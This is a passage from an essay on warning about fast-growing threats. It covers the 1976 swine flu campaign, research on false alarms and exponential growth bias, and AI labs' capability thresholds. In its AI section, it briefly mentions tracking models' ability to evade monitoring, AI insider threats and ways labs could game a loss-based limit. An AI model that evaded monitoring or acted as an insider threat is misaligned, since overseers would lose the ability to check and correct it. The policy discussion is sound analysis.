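Manufacturers had to start in spring to make enough vaccine by autumn. In March David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended making vaccine for the whole population and giving it to them, and he presented the choice as "go or no go". Officials expressed less uncertainty as the advice moved up the government. David Mathews, the health secretary, wrote to the White House budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year, although no evidence supported such a projection. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress provided $135 million for it.

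Over the summer no outbreak appeared anywhere in the world. The programme went ahead anyway, after Congress agreed that the government would take on the manufacturers' liability, which insurers had refused to cover. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. Doctors then began reporting cases among the vaccinated of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses and sometimes kills, and the government stopped the programme on 16 December. Later analysis put the extra risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred cases in total. In a pandemic like that of 1918, this harm would have been small compared with the benefit, but there was no pandemic. Because the virus had died out before anyone was vaccinated, people can be sure that the alarm was false. Such certainty is rare, because a threat that people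 have averted can look the same as a false alarm.

The decision was defensible by the cost-loss rule, because a repeat of 1918 would have done so much damage that even a chance of a few percent could justify spending $135 million. Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise officials for committing themselves early to "deciding more than had to be decided". The vaccine had to be made without delay, but the plan also committed officials to injecting it, which could have waited. Neither the president nor his health secretary had a scheduled review of the evidence, so a summer without any cases did not prompt a new decision. In March, Russell Alexander, one of the government's vaccine advisers, had asked what evidence would lead them to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody gave him a clear answer.

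Sencer and his colleagues argued against stockpiling because influenza can cross a country in weeks. The campaign took ten weeks to reach about a fifth of the population, so vaccine released from a stockpile after the first outbreaks would have reached many people late. This is the case in the table where late protection saves only part of the loss, and the argument deserves more weight than the programme's reputation suggests. But it does not explain why the campaign started in October with no second outbreak on record. The officials could also have begun with the people at highest risk, or had local clinics ready to start at once.

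### Cheap, reversible first steps

One can calculate the value of separating the parts of a decision. In the earlier example, suppose a preparatory step costs 1 now and ensures that late protection works fully instead of saving only half. Preparing and then waiting costs 1 + 2 = 3 on average, compared with 5 for acting now and 7 for waiting unprepared. The step would be worth taking at any cost up to 3. Making and storing vaccine in 1976 would have been a step of this kind, though an expensive one.

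A good first step preserves the ability to act later and can be undone if the threat turns out not to be real. Ordering equipment, collecting better data and drafting emergency rules usually qualify, but vaccinating people does not, because it can't be undone. The same distinction applies to warnings. A scientist who sees an alarming growth rate can ask colleagues to check it and tell the responsible agency what would confirm or refute it, before telling the public that a catastrophe is coming. When the doubling time is short, those two steps must take hours or days, or they will delay preparation.

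### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

People who hold back a warning often fear that a false alarm will make the audience trust the next warning less. If a false alarm does additional damage F to later warnings in this way, acting is worthwhile only when p is above (C + F)/(L + F). With C at 5, L at 100 and F at 10, the threshold rises from 5 percent to nearly 14 percent, so a threat with a 10 percent chance no longer justifies protection. Failing to warn of a real threat also damages trust, which lowers the threshold. The evidence on how large F is in practice is mixed.

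The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the classic experiments on false alarms, described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again while recording physical signs of fear such as heart rate. They reacted less strongly to the new threat. This is good evidence that a false alarm weakens fear, but weaker evidence that it discourages protective action, since people can take shelter without being very frightened.

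In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in regions with different shares of false tornado warnings, controlling for other influences on casualties. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a higher share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit from longer notice, so they concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by warning more or less readily.

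LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the effect of false alarms experimentally in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. Participants (354, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*) played officials deciding each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A computer aid gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salting on nights that stayed above freezing. Participants followed the advice less after many false alarms, but the effect was moderate, and a slightly lower false-alarm rate made no significant difference. A very low rate also led to worse decisions, presumably because an aid that seldom gives false alarms also misses more freezing nights. Adding the probability of freezing to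 the forecast improved both compliance and the quality of decisions.

Newer surveys give conflicting results on whether false alarms change how people respond to warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States about tornado warnings. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action, and people who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. An earlier study that compared survey answers with county records found that actual false-alarm rates did predict behaviour. In both studies, people's beliefs about the local rate were unrelated to the actual rate. It is hard to see how a rate that people do not know could change their behaviour, except through habit or what their neighbours do when the siren sounds.

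Several differences in method could explain the disagreement. Breznitz measured fear, Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, and the surveys recorded what people said they did. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants saw dozens of forecasts in a row and learned the result of each, so they could judge the aid's accuracy in a way that residents cannot judge the weather service's. Only the regional comparison counted deaths, but regions with many false alarms may differ in ways the statistics don't account for, such as how people build houses or how many tornadoes strike at night.

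The effect can be large when false alarms come close together and people know they were false. In Carnation, Washington, the alarm for a dam upstream has gone off repeatedly by mistake. Each time, the mayor has driven to the evacuation site and waited for residents, and Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that nobody comes. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. If the dam fails, that delay may use up all the time available to evacuate.

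Tornadoes, icy roads and dams differ greatly from pandemics and AI. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within the hour, whereas a warning about an exponential threat can look false for months while the threat grows. Tornado warnings issued up to about 15 minutes ahead reduce casualties, but longer notice has been associated with more deaths than no warning at all, possibly because people conclude after 15 quiet minutes that nothing is coming. If so, anyone who warns early about a slow-doubling threat should say when the harm would become visible, so that people don't take a quiet interval as evidence against the warning.

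Overall, the research suggests that F is modest for an ordinary false alarm, which makes it a weak reason to keep quiet about a serious threat. The evidence for including a probability in the warning is stronger. In a laboratory game built on the cost-loss rule, firm recommendations to take precautions were especially vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect, because they implied a certainty that events then contradicted. Forecasts that combined a recommendation with a probability kept most of the advantages of each.

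### Triggers fixed in advance

People can also answer Russell Alexander's question, what evidence would change the plan, before a crisis. They can agree on a trigger, which consists of a measurement, the level that counts, and the action that follows. Agreeing early settles the argument about costs before anyone has invested money or reputation in one answer. It also stops people from asking for slightly more evidence each time some arrives.

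When a threat keeps doubling, the trigger for action must be well below the harmful level. If a measure takes D days to work and the threat doubles every T days, the trigger can be no higher than K × 2^(−D/T), where K is the harmful level. If K is London's 800 intensive-care beds, the highest safe trigger is about 115 patients when the number of patients doubles every five days and measures take two weeks to work. With a doubling time of three days and a delay of three weeks, it is 6 patients. Waiting until half the beds were full would have been far too late in either case.

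But a trigger of 6 patients would produce many false alarms, since a handful of cases may lead to nothing. The usual solution is a series of triggers, with cheap, reversible steps at the low levels and costly ones higher up. This applies the cost-loss rule, because a step that costs little is justified at a low probability.

People may ignore a trigger even when it was fixed in advance. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that if an AI company's model technically crosses a danger threshold in a way that looks harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He also expects that a company would act on an obviously risky model that had not crossed the threshold. He would still prefer companies to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count. If the people bound by a trigger decide case by case whether it applies, they are again deciding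 under pressure.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, out of concern that AI systems could improve their successors faster than people can follow. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the policy's two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in a single year. For the second, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

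The policy applies when the company comes to "observe or expect" the doubling. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed the doubling in its current models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

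Counting expected progress makes sense for the same reason that London's trigger had to be low. Test scores are lagging indicators, so by the time they show an acceleration, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in a revision on 2 November it added that this had already happened.

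The observed figures also could not have settled the matter. In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed it.

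METR's later estimate was no more decisive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speedup since October 2025 at a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. A measure this imprecise cannot distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. Waiting until the best estimate passes 2 means requiring roughly an even chance that the line has been crossed. Under the cost-loss rule, a much lower probability is enough if the burden of precautions is small compared with the harm.

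Relying on expectations makes the decision harder to check. An outside evaluator could examine the data on past acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models. The filing omits the models' names and the size and timing of the acceleration the company expects. Readers therefore know that the trigger was activated but cannot judge whether it should have been.

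The response that this threshold triggers is also incomplete. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to look for threats from human and AI insiders, and test its models' alignment more systematically. But it was still "evaluating the implications" when it made the announcement, and it says it cannot commit alone to the more demanding measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, without a current model forcing it to, which goes against Mowshowitz's prediction. The declaration will mean more if the company then gives up something significant because of it.

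### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's proposal of the same month would attach a trigger to model training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the figures behind the sevenfold acceleration in the company's pretraining loss. He argued that all developers should use this measure, which can also be expressed as perplexity, to set shared safety standards. Perplexity expresses a model's average uncertainty about what comes next in a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit and not go past it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

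On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the post *People must remain in control of the future*. Their version would loosen the limits as safety methods improve. It also reverses the usual burden of proof by stopping development at the limit until there is evidence of adequate safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, development continues and precautions are added when there is evidence of danger. OpenAI's arrangement is safer for a fast-growing threat, because delay in gathering evidence no longer reduces the time left to act. Its weakness is a lack of detail. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

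Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that pretraining loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Most importantly, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point with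 GPT-4o and o3, which have similar losses but score 22 points apart.

Kaplan also objects that companies could avoid the limit, with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. He argues that the limit would give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

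Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a more favourable view after listing similar problems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) illustrate how the limit could be gamed with a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives no probability to a letter that real texts contain. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. The researchers also think it plausible that base models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

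Their other main worry is what they call overhang. If companies keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds, they will accumulate progress they have not used. A company that breaks the limit, or is released from it, could then catch up very quickly, so a six-month limit might provide much less than six months of usable time. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay helps unless the later burst does more harm than the extra time does good, and because a flawed standard can be improved. They would like it better if it also restricted research into training methods.

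Kaplan's alternative is to track several measures alongside loss: the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. How these are combined would matter as much as which ones are chosen. If crossing any one threshold triggers action, a company cannot avoid action by manipulating a single number, but there will be more false alarms. If action requires crossing every threshold, false alarms will be rare, but a company can avoid action by keeping one number down. The first rule suits less disruptive steps, such as an outside inspection. A halt to training is far more disruptive, so it needs stronger evidence, but it cannot wait for proof if the capabilities in question are doubling every few months.

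## Explaining growth to people who expect it to be steady

Most people misjudge a quantity that keeps doubling, even when they have the correct figures. Psychologists have studied this error since the 1970s, and during the Covid-19 pandemic several teams tested ways of presenting growth that reduce the error.

### What people get wrong

*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) describes exponential growth bias as a widespread tendency to treat exponential growth as a straight line when judging it by intuition. Suppose a country has 974 cases of a disease and the number grows by 26 percent a day. The first day adds 253 cases. Someone who expects 253 new cases every day will predict about 8,600 cases after 30 days. The correct answer is about a million, because new cases cause further cases.

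Many people fall somewhere between these two answers, so researchers use formulas to measure how biased a person is. An early one comes from a 1975 study in which the Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar and his colleague Sagaria asked people to extend fast-growing series of numbers. If a quantity starts at x₀ and grows by a fraction g in each period, its size after t periods is x₀(1 + g)ᵗ. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people's answers fitted x₀(1 + g)^(βt), apart from a multiplier close to 1. β is 1 for an accurate person and lower for a biased one. In 1978, Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that β in those experiments was typically below 0.2. A person with a β of 0.2 judges 30 days of growth as if it were six. In the example, they would expect about 3,900 cases, which is fewer than even steady growth would produce.

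The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff use a different formula, x₀[(1 + αg)ᵗ + (1 − α)gt], where α is the share of the growth that a person compounds. The person treats the rest as steady. An α of 1 is accurate and an α of 0 gives a straight line. In *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* (2016), Levy and Tasoff estimated that about a third of people in a representative American sample had an α of 0. Even a partial bias leads to large underestimates over a long period. Someone with an α of 0.65 would expect about 108,000 cases in the example, a ninth of the true number.

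Wagenaar and Timmers found that more data points did not help people overcome the bias, and Levy and Tasoff found that a simple graph did not help either. But in an early experiment, reported in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made considerably smaller errors when growth was shown as a decreasing quantity. For an epidemic, this might mean reporting that one person in 800 has the infection, then one in 400, then one in 200.

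### Why people do not ask for help

People who misjudge exponential growth could get the right answer from someone else. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2017) tested whether people realize they need this help. They asked 96 students in California 32 questions about how investments grow. The students could earn up to $25 for accuracy on one randomly chosen question, and they stated in advance how much they would pay for the correct answer to each question.

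Students without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67 to them, but they offered only $5.70 for it. Eighty-six percent of the students were overconfident, and the most biased tended to be the most overconfident. A spreadsheet did not significantly improve their answers, although they were willing to pay about $4.50 for one.

People who misjudge a warning are therefore unlikely to ask for clarification, so whoever gives the warning has to do the calculation for them. If the warning is "Cases are growing by 26 percent a day," the audience has to do the calculation themselves.

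### Correcting people's estimates of Covid-19

During the pandemic, researchers could study a real exponential process that almost everyone was following. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people estimated the number of cases in the United States on each of the previous five days. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they did not simply think the epidemic was small. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

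This experiment measured people's beliefs about figures already in the news, not their ability to project future ones. Some of the error could come from hazy memory, since someone who remembers only a rough level for the week will guess similar numbers for every day.

In the second experiment, half the participants first read three sentences saying that many people wrongly think cases rise at a constant pace, and that the number of American patients was doubling every three days. They still underestimated the growth, but by less than the other group, and they were more supportive of social distancing. The text combined a warning about the bias with a doubling time, so the result does not show which helped.

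In the third experiment, everyone read the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Half of them worked in five steps, estimating the number after every three days. Their final estimates were 173 percent higher than those of people who predicted the 15-day number directly, and they were again more supportive of distancing. Both groups had the doubling time, so having it was not enough, and people also needed to apply it repeatedly.

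In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (2021), the political scientists Jäckle and Ettensperger repeated the third experiment with German students in November 2020. They expected less bias because most of the students had recently studied mathematics at school and politicians had been talking about exponential growth for months. All the students read that American cases had risen from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days, and estimated the total 15 days later, which would have been 1.6 million if the doubling had continued. Of the 124 students with usable answers, 61 were also advised to double the number every three days and given space to write down the intermediate results. Their estimates were 142 percent higher than those of the other 63.

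The advice affected opinions less consistently. Students who had received it were more in favour of limits on social contacts, but not clearly more in favour of closing restaurants, compulsory masks or teaching partly from home. One significant result out of four, in a small sample, is modest evidence. Jäckle and Ettensperger also criticised the American data. They suspected that 10 to 15 percent of the participants had not read the questions properly or had clicked at random, which pushed the estimates up. Since the Germans' estimates improved about as much as the Americans', the finding that step-by-step calculation helps looks solid, but the finding that it changes opinions is weaker.

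### Growth rates, doubling times and time gained

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) compared four ways of describing the same epidemic. The participants were 459 students in Switzerland, none studying science, technology or mathematics, who answered online on 25 and 26 March 2020, when schools and non-essential shops were closed.

The scenario was the one above, with 974 cases growing by 26 percent a day, or doubling every three days. Measures such as distancing would cut the growth to 9 percent a day, or a doubling every eight days. Each student saw one version, which gave either growth rates or doubling times. Students estimated either the number of cases in 30 days or the time it would take to reach a million, with and without the measures. They also estimated how many cases the measures would avoid or how much time they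 would gain. Schonger and Sele asked the students not to use calculators.

The table shows the median answer, the correct answer in brackets, and the share of students who underestimated the growth or, in the last column, the benefit.

| What the version gave and asked for | Without measures | With measures | Benefit of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, number of cases | 15,000 (999,253), 90% | 5,000 (12,923), 65% | 8,600 avoided (986,330), 94% |
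| Doubling time, number of cases | 256,000 (997,376), 67% | 15,000 (13,105), 41% | 82,000 avoided (984,271), 87% |
| Growth rate, time | 30 days (30), 42% | 90 days (80), 54% | 60 days gained (50), 44% |
| Doubling time, time | 30 days (30), 21% | 80 days (80), 28% | 50 days gained (50), 36% |

The errors in the first column are easier to grasp in days. An outbreak like this reaches 15,000 cases on day 12, so the median student who saw a growth rate was 18 days behind the epidemic, while the median student who saw a doubling time was about six days behind. That is a much smaller error, though six days can still be all the time available to act.

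The questions about time were easier because people can answer them correctly by thinking in steady steps. Going from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings, which is 30 days at three days each and 80 days at eight days each. The measures add five days to each doubling, so they gain 50 days. Nobody has to double a large number repeatedly. Miscounting by one doubling also matters less, because it changes the time by only three days at the faster rate but changes the number of cases by a factor of two.

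The median answer was correct, but even in the best version 36 percent of people underestimated the time the measures would gain, not significantly fewer than the 44 percent in the version with growth rates. The scenario also used convenient numbers, and an outbreak that doubled every 4.3 days would be harder to work out.

People underestimated how many cases the measures would avoid, even relative to their own forecasts. Among students who answered the question about avoided cases first, 66 percent of those who saw growth rates and 76 percent of those who saw doubling times gave a number smaller than the difference between their own forecasts with and without the measures. An official who publishes both forecasts should therefore state the difference as well.

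Knowing about the bias did little to protect students from it. At the end of the study, Schonger and Sele asked them how they thought the others had done. In the two versions about numbers of cases, 83 percent of those who saw growth rates and 91 percent of those who saw doubling times thought that most other participants had guessed too low, but most of these students had guessed too low themselves. A speaker who reminds an audience that people underestimate exponential growth may be repeating what they already know without improving their estimates.

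### Numbers and charts

News reports usually show an epidemic as a line on a chart, which may not be the best choice. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2021), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, showed 334 people in 43 countries three weeks of real case counts from unnamed countries and asked them to predict the next two weeks, with extra pay for accuracy. On a logarithmic scale, the median person missed 42 percent of the growth in the first predicted week and 46 percent over both. In the later phase of the outbreaks, cases reached an average of 55,934 by the second week, but the median prediction was 18,000.

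Participants who were shown the past counts as plain numbers were significantly less biased than those who were shown a graph. Experience did not seem to help, because people in countries with more than 1,000 cases were more biased than people in countries with fewer than 100.

For those who do use a chart, the main decision is the scale. On a linear scale, equal distances stand for equal additions, such as 200, 400 and 600. On a logarithmic scale, they stand for equal multiplications, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, so exponential growth becomes a straight line. The evidence on which scale is better looks contradictory. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) found that people who saw Covid-19 deaths on a logarithmic scale understood the pandemic's past course less well and predicted its future course less accurately.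 But *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found in an experiment that the logarithmic scale helped people anticipate growth of about 31 percent, and that their predictions no longer depended on how far up the vertical axis went.

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suggested that linear and logarithmic scales suit different tasks. They showed 95 Lithuanian students charts of invented case counts for three countries on one scale or the other. When asked to read a value off the chart, 86 percent got it right on the linear scale and 42 percent on the logarithmic one. A common mistake was to read the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic scale as 500, when it is about 300. When asked which of two countries a third would follow, 96 percent were right on the logarithmic scale and 60 percent on the linear one. When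 asked to predict a number several days ahead, students guessed too low on the linear scale and too high on the logarithmic one.

This explains some of the disagreement, but not why Romano and colleagues found worse predictions on the logarithmic scale. In the Lithuanian experiment, two slides of explanation raised the share who judged the third country correctly on the linear chart from 61 to 93 percent. Computer science students did no better than language students before seeing the slides but learned more from them.

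The scale may matter less for opinions. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* reports a survey of 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. Some saw a linear chart of the country's cases, some a logarithmic one and some no chart, and this made no difference to their support for confinement. Romano and colleagues, by contrast, found differences in policy preferences and worry.

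A sensible default is to give recent counts as numbers and show what has happened on a linear chart. A logarithmic chart is useful for comparing outbreaks or checking whether growth is slowing, because a slowdown bends the line. It needs labels between the powers of ten and a sentence explaining that a straight line means steady doubling.

### Whether understanding growth makes people more cautious

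Better explanations improve a warning only if they change what people do. The randomised experiments by Lammers and colleagues and by Jäckle and Ettensperger show that explanations change people's estimates of growth and, less reliably, their stated support for restrictions. Neither team checked whether participants stayed at home. People who have just worked out that an epidemic will be enormous may also say they favour restrictions because they feel the researcher expects it.

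Studies of behaviour rely on what people report, and they compare people who differ in other ways too. In the survey by Banerjee and colleagues, more biased people said they complied less with safety rules, especially staying at home and avoiding gatherings, but wore masks more often. The researchers do not claim that the bias caused either difference. For *Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior* (2020), Nikolov, Pape and colleagues followed about 900 people in seven American states between May and July 2020. More biased people reported less distancing, even after the researchers allowed for income, education and cognitive skills. Demographic characteristics were stronger predictors than the bias.

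The main evidence on the other side is *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic* (Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 991 people in Chile, 1,500 in China, 775 in Italy and 3,614 in the United States. It asked how long a disease would take to infect a city of a million people. The share who chose three weeks, the answer counted as correct, ranged from 13 percent in the United States to 22 percent in Italy.

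In Chile, China and Italy, people's understanding of exponential growth had no clear connection with their stated willingness to wear masks, avoid crowds, keep children at home or avoid hospitals. In China, people who chose three weeks were slightly less willing to wear a mask than those who chose two months. Fear usually predicted willingness better than understanding did, though not in Chile. In the United States, where the questions were about policy, understanding did make a difference. People who chose three weeks were nearly 20 percentage points more likely than those who chose a year to worry that restrictions would end too soon.

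Two features of the survey make its negative results less conclusive. The average willingness to wear a mask was already above 90 percent in Chile and China, so a better understanding of growth could not have raised it much. The question is also ambiguous. In it, one person infects two others on the first day, and each infected person then infects two more a day. "Three weeks" is the right answer if people are infectious for only one day. If they stay infectious, cases triple daily and the whole city has the disease in about 13 days. Some of the people who answered "two weeks" may therefore have understood the growth best.

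The results are easier to reconcile if we separate policy from personal conduct. A better forecast helps in judging whether a government should impose restrictions, because that depends on how large the epidemic will become. Whether one person should stay at home also depends on their job, their own risk and what their neighbours do. Someone can understand doubling and still think that one more trip to the shops makes no difference.

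Some evidence about real decisions comes from personal finance. Levy and Tasoff describe a study by Stango and Zinman of the period before American lenders had to disclose the annual interest rate on personal loans. Borrowers paid higher rates if they made larger errors about interest. The gap between more and less biased borrowers narrowed after the law required lenders to tell them the rate, even though it didn't teach them how to calculate it.

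Evidence on explaining epidemic growth is still limited. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, planned a systematic review but found only about a dozen suitable studies, which were too varied to combine statistically. A clearer explanation will probably win some support for protective measures, but it is unlikely to change behaviour on its own.

### How much official delay the bias explains

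The bias may explain why some governments respond slowly, but public remarks alone don't show whether a politician misunderstands the growth or understands it and has reasons to play it down. Lammers and colleagues cite President Trump as an example of the bias, because he focused on the low number of early American cases and did not seem to realise how fast it could rise.

The experiments above did not test serving ministers. The closest evidence may be Schonger and Sele's *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), a further analysis of the Swiss data. Many of the students were studying law, medicine or architecture, and Schonger and Sele describe them as the kind of people who might one day hold elected office. The students were badly wrong when they relied on intuition.

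Ministers with advisers do not have to rely on intuition. Chris Whitty's paper of 18 March 2020 gave the prime minister a doubling time and the number of days until London's intensive-care beds would be full, so readers did not have to calculate exponential growth themselves. This was very close to the format that worked best in Switzerland. The bigger problem was that the paper's estimate of the doubling time was too long.

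So the bias could delay action by weeks where nobody has done the calculation, but by much less once a minister has the forecast. It most plausibly causes delay early on, when cases are few and officials are deciding whether to ask for a forecast at all. It could also slow a government indirectly, if ministers wait because they expect a public that sees only small numbers to reject restrictions. It does not explain why a government that has read and accepted a forecast date would still wait days to act.

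### One forecast, rewritten

An official might announce the Swiss scenario this way: "The country has 974 cases. The number is growing by 26 percent a day, and distancing would reduce this to 9 percent." Every figure is correct, but 94 percent of the students who saw the scenario in this form underestimated how much distancing would achieve.

The experiments suggest that an announcement should give a doubling time instead of a growth rate, write out the first few doublings, give the date on which cases will reach a level that matters, and say how much time the measures would gain. Researchers tested these changes in different experiments, so it is unclear how much they would help in combination.

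The Swiss scenario also left out the response delay by assuming that the measures slowed the disease at once. If they take two weeks to work, cases will keep doubling every three days until then, and nearly five of the ten doublings that lead to a million cases will already have happened. The country will reach a million cases on about day 57 instead of day 80, so the measures will gain 27 days instead of 50. Each additional three days of delay shortens the time gained by another five days.

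A forecast also needs a range. If cases double every four days instead of three, the country reaches a million on day 40 without measures. The time gained is then 26 days, so it barely changes, and three days of waiting costs only three. With those additions, the announcement would read:

> The country has 974 known cases, and the number is doubling every three to four days. At the faster rate, there will be about 2,000 cases in three days, 4,000 in six, 8,000 in nine and 16,000 in twelve. We will reach a million in 30 days, or in 40 at the slower rate. If we start distancing today, the spread will slow in about two weeks, and the millionth case will be delayed by almost four weeks. Every three days we wait will shorten that delay by three to five days.

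## Choosing a messenger people will believe

People can understand a forecast and still not believe the person who gives it. Most can't count infections or test an AI model themselves, so they have to decide how much to rely on the speaker. Psychologists split that judgement into expertise (how much the speaker knows about the subject) and trustworthiness (how honestly the speaker is likely to report what they know). A drug company, for example, knows more about its own vaccine than anyone else, but people may still doubt what it tells them.

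### Expertise and trustworthiness

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students four short articles on current controversies. Each article ended with the name of an author or periodical, which varied between students. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 percent trusted.

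Trusted sources moved opinion towards the article's conclusion in a net 23 percent of cases, compared with 6.6 percent for distrusted sources. For the submarine article, the figures were 36 percent for the trusted source and zero for *Pravda*. The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84 and 82 percent of the quiz questions correctly. A clearer explanation would not have made *Pravda* more persuasive, because its readers understood the article but did not believe it.

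Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen to about 12 percent, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen to 14. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people gradually stop connecting what they read with who wrote it. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, but Kumkale and Albarracín, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the later research and found the same delayed rise under certain conditions. It was stronger when the arguments were good, when people were able or motivated to think about them, and when they learned about the source only after the message. The delayed rise is little help to someone warning of a fast-growing threat, because an epidemic that doubles every three days grows more than 600-fold in four weeks.

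Oppenheimer was an expert whom American students considered honest, so the experiment cannot show which quality mattered. Susmann and Wegener (2022) tested the two qualities separately in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*. Their 226 participants read about a warehouse fire that investigators first linked to carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders. A police investigator later said there was no evidence of such materials. Some participants read that he had investigated hundreds of fires, and others that this was his first. Some also read that he owned a lot of stock in the warehouse company, which would fall in value if the materials had been there.

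Participants believed the investigator with 20 years of experience more than the novice, but only when he owned no stock and so had nothing to gain. A second study with 353 people had similar results. A correction after a fire differs from a warning before one, but the finding suggests that a messenger with a stake in whether people believe the warning will get little benefit from listing more qualifications.

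Pornpitakpan (2004) reviewed five decades of research in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* and concluded that credible sources are usually more persuasive, though credibility is a drawback under some conditions.

### Speaking against one's own interest

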